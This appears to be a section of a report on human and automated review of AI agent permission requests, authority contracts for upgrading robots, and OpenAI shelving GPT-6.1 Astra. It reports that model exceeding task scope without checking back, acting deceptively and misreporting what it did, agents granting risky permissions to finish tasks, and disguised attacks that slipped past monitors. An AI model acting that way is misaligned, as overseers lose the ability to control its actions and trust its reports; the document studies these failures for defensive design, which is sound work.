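The decision table sends difficult cases to a person, so its value depends on how well people review them. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which ask for permission before they run commands or change files. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of these requests. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners published in October, cites an earlier figure of 93%. In its survey, 47.7% of respondents believed they read permission requests carefully, while one participant said there was no way to go through them all.

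Most requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. A better test is to include dangerous commands and count how many the reviewers block. The blog Hyrax reports such a test by Anthropic, in which people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier caught 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't decline. Anthropic ran the test on its own product while promoting the classifier, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

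People also try to avoid approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of file misuse. In 80 of those cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompts gave too little information. In a small study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

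These results may not transfer fully to upgrades. A programmer may see dozens of requests in an hour, each about a small step, whereas a robot's supervisor might see one upgrade a week. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. People may reject plans more often because the plans don't suit them rather than because the plans are dangerous. Still, the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a substantial proposal than to another small step, and an upgrade is also a substantial proposal.

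### Fewer questions or a question every time

The argument for fewer questions is that attention runs out. Suppose a filter forwards only some requests, including a share $f$ of the dangerous ones. If reviewers with few requests block 17% of the dangerous ones they see, and tired reviewers block 5%, the filter improves the result when

$$0.17f > 0.05,$$

that is, when it forwards at least about 30% of the dangerous requests. Even a mediocre filter would pass this test. The calculation assumes that the number of requests caused the decline and that all dangerous requests are equally harmful. It also shows how little filtering achieves by itself, since a perfect filter would still leave reviewers blocking only 17%. Better descriptions and more choices have to do the rest.

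*Options, Not Clicks* tested one such design, ConLeash, which offers limited-scope approvals and doesn't ask again about calls within a boundary the user has already set. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with the comparison prompts. The study had few participants and measured their choices, not how many attacks those choices stopped.

The argument for asking every time is that circumstances change. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context. For example, a supervisor may know that visitors are coming to the factory this week, which no manifest or policy mentions. A filter's mistakes also go unnoticed, because nobody reviews the requests it wrongly holds back. Asking about every upgrade may be manageable, too. SchemaCaps required 645 new approvals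 for 39 tool servers over about 20 months, which is less than one a month per server.

The gate should probably ask the supervisor about a new version whenever authority grows or policy requires approval, and not otherwise. It can decide most of this by comparing sets, without guessing what will interest the supervisor. Rights whose use could injure someone should require new approval for every version, even if the old version had them, because different code may use them differently.

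A language model could also replace the reviewer, but the results depend heavily on which model is used. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested agents that operate phone apps and answer permission pop-ups themselves. The four models granted between 20.9% and 63.6% of the riskier requests on average. Refusing a request could make it harder for these agents to finish their task. A separate classifier doesn't have that conflict, which may partly explain Anthropic's better results. The same conflict is another reason not to let the process that produced a candidate review it.

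Sandboxes can reduce the number of permission questions without needing a reviewer, because a module can't harm resources it can't reach. But as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out, someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability. A request to widen the sandbox is a request for more authority, so it needs the same review as other such requests.

### Widening authority by signature

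An approval is easy to miss among thousands of log entries. Two designs from the same group as *Governed Capability Evolution* make an increase in authority a distinct event that outsiders can verify. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) gives each robot a boundary contract that lists the robot's purpose, what it must never do, its maximum authority, its capabilities and who may update it. A hash of the contract serves as the robot's identity.

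The robot may learn and replace its skills freely within the contract, and the system logs these changes without altering the hash. To go beyond the contract, the robot needs a change signed with the operator's key. The signature produces a new hash, which goes into a public log that nobody can edit. For example, the robot may note that a glass shelf flexes and needs a gentler grip, but learning a general rule to override grip limits when uncertain would go beyond the contract.

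The contract is useful only if the runtime detects actions that exceed it. Qin and colleagues tested four monitors on 32 attacks that disguised a forbidden effect, for example by reaching a file through a second name. A monitor that checked only the name of an action allowed 75% of the attacks, one that searched the action's text for forbidden terms allowed 50%, and one that analysed file paths in advance allowed 25%. A monitor that traced what each action touched as it ran allowed none.

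The perfect score calls for caution because the researchers chose the attacks themselves and built the tracing monitor after one kind of attack had already defeated simpler monitors. They tested it in a separate software environment, not in the robot runtime. Their guarantee requires a monitor that always identifies effects correctly, and no general method can do this for arbitrary programs. The guarantee could apply to a robot only if the robot used a limited set of well-defined actions.

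*ICAN-DEPLOY* uses a hash to keep a robot's certificate valid during upgrades. The robot's identity is

$$\text{ID} = H(p, e, r, N, a, v),$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $p$ the robot's basic instructions and $v$ the version of the runtime. The other four entries are hashes of its environment rules ($e$), runtime policy ($r$), capability names ($N$) and assigned persona ($a$). Module versions are missing on purpose. Replacing version 1.2 of the grasping module with version 1.3 leaves the identity unchanged, whereas adding a module or editing the policy changes it and requires a separate operation.

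In 100 simulated upgrades of a robot arm, the identity hash never changed. When Qin and colleagues included module versions in the hash, every upgrade produced three different hashes. They recognise that the stable result follows almost directly from leaving versions out. They also name the main limitation, that a new version of the grasping module with much more aggressive movements has the same identity as the old one.

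Neither design would necessarily require a signature for version 1.3 in the fenced cell. Its 28 N is below the policy's 30 N, so if the contract sets the same limit, the increase counts as ordinary improvement. One remedy would be for $N$ to cover each module's granted rights as well as its name:

$$N = H\big((n_1, G_1), \dots, (n_k, G_k)\big),$$

where $n_i$ is the name of module $i$ and $G_i$ the set of calls it may make. An upgrade that fixed a fault and kept the same rights would leave the identity unchanged, while an approval of 28 N would change it and require a signature.

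Requiring more signatures would bring back the problem of tired reviewers. Qin and colleagues expect signing to become a ritual if operators have to do it too often, and suggest a lighter form of signature for routine increases within an envelope approved in advance. Each light signature should count against that envelope, so that several small increases can't add up to more than it allows.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

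OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows what a gate may need to cover. The company announced the decision on 28 September 2026, having planned to release the language model in October in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in the company's own tests the model tended to exceed the scope of its tasks without checking back, behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done.

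The model had improved in another respect. It was less likely to stop before finishing a task, so a test that measured only completed tasks would have favoured the new version. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes continued without asking for permission and used outside tools even when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles.

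A comparison of permissions could have missed the problem, which lay in how the model used its access and when it paused for approval. OpenAI found it by testing the model's behaviour and comparing the results with those of an earlier version. The model's inaccurate accounts of its actions also make a restricted release harder to justify, because a supervisor who approves each step needs to know what the agent has already done, and with this model only an independent log could have shown that.

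OpenAI gave no new release date, according to a Reuters report relayed in Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. Digital Trends reports that the company planned to investigate the cause and continue work on the underlying model, which could help shape later versions of GPT-6.
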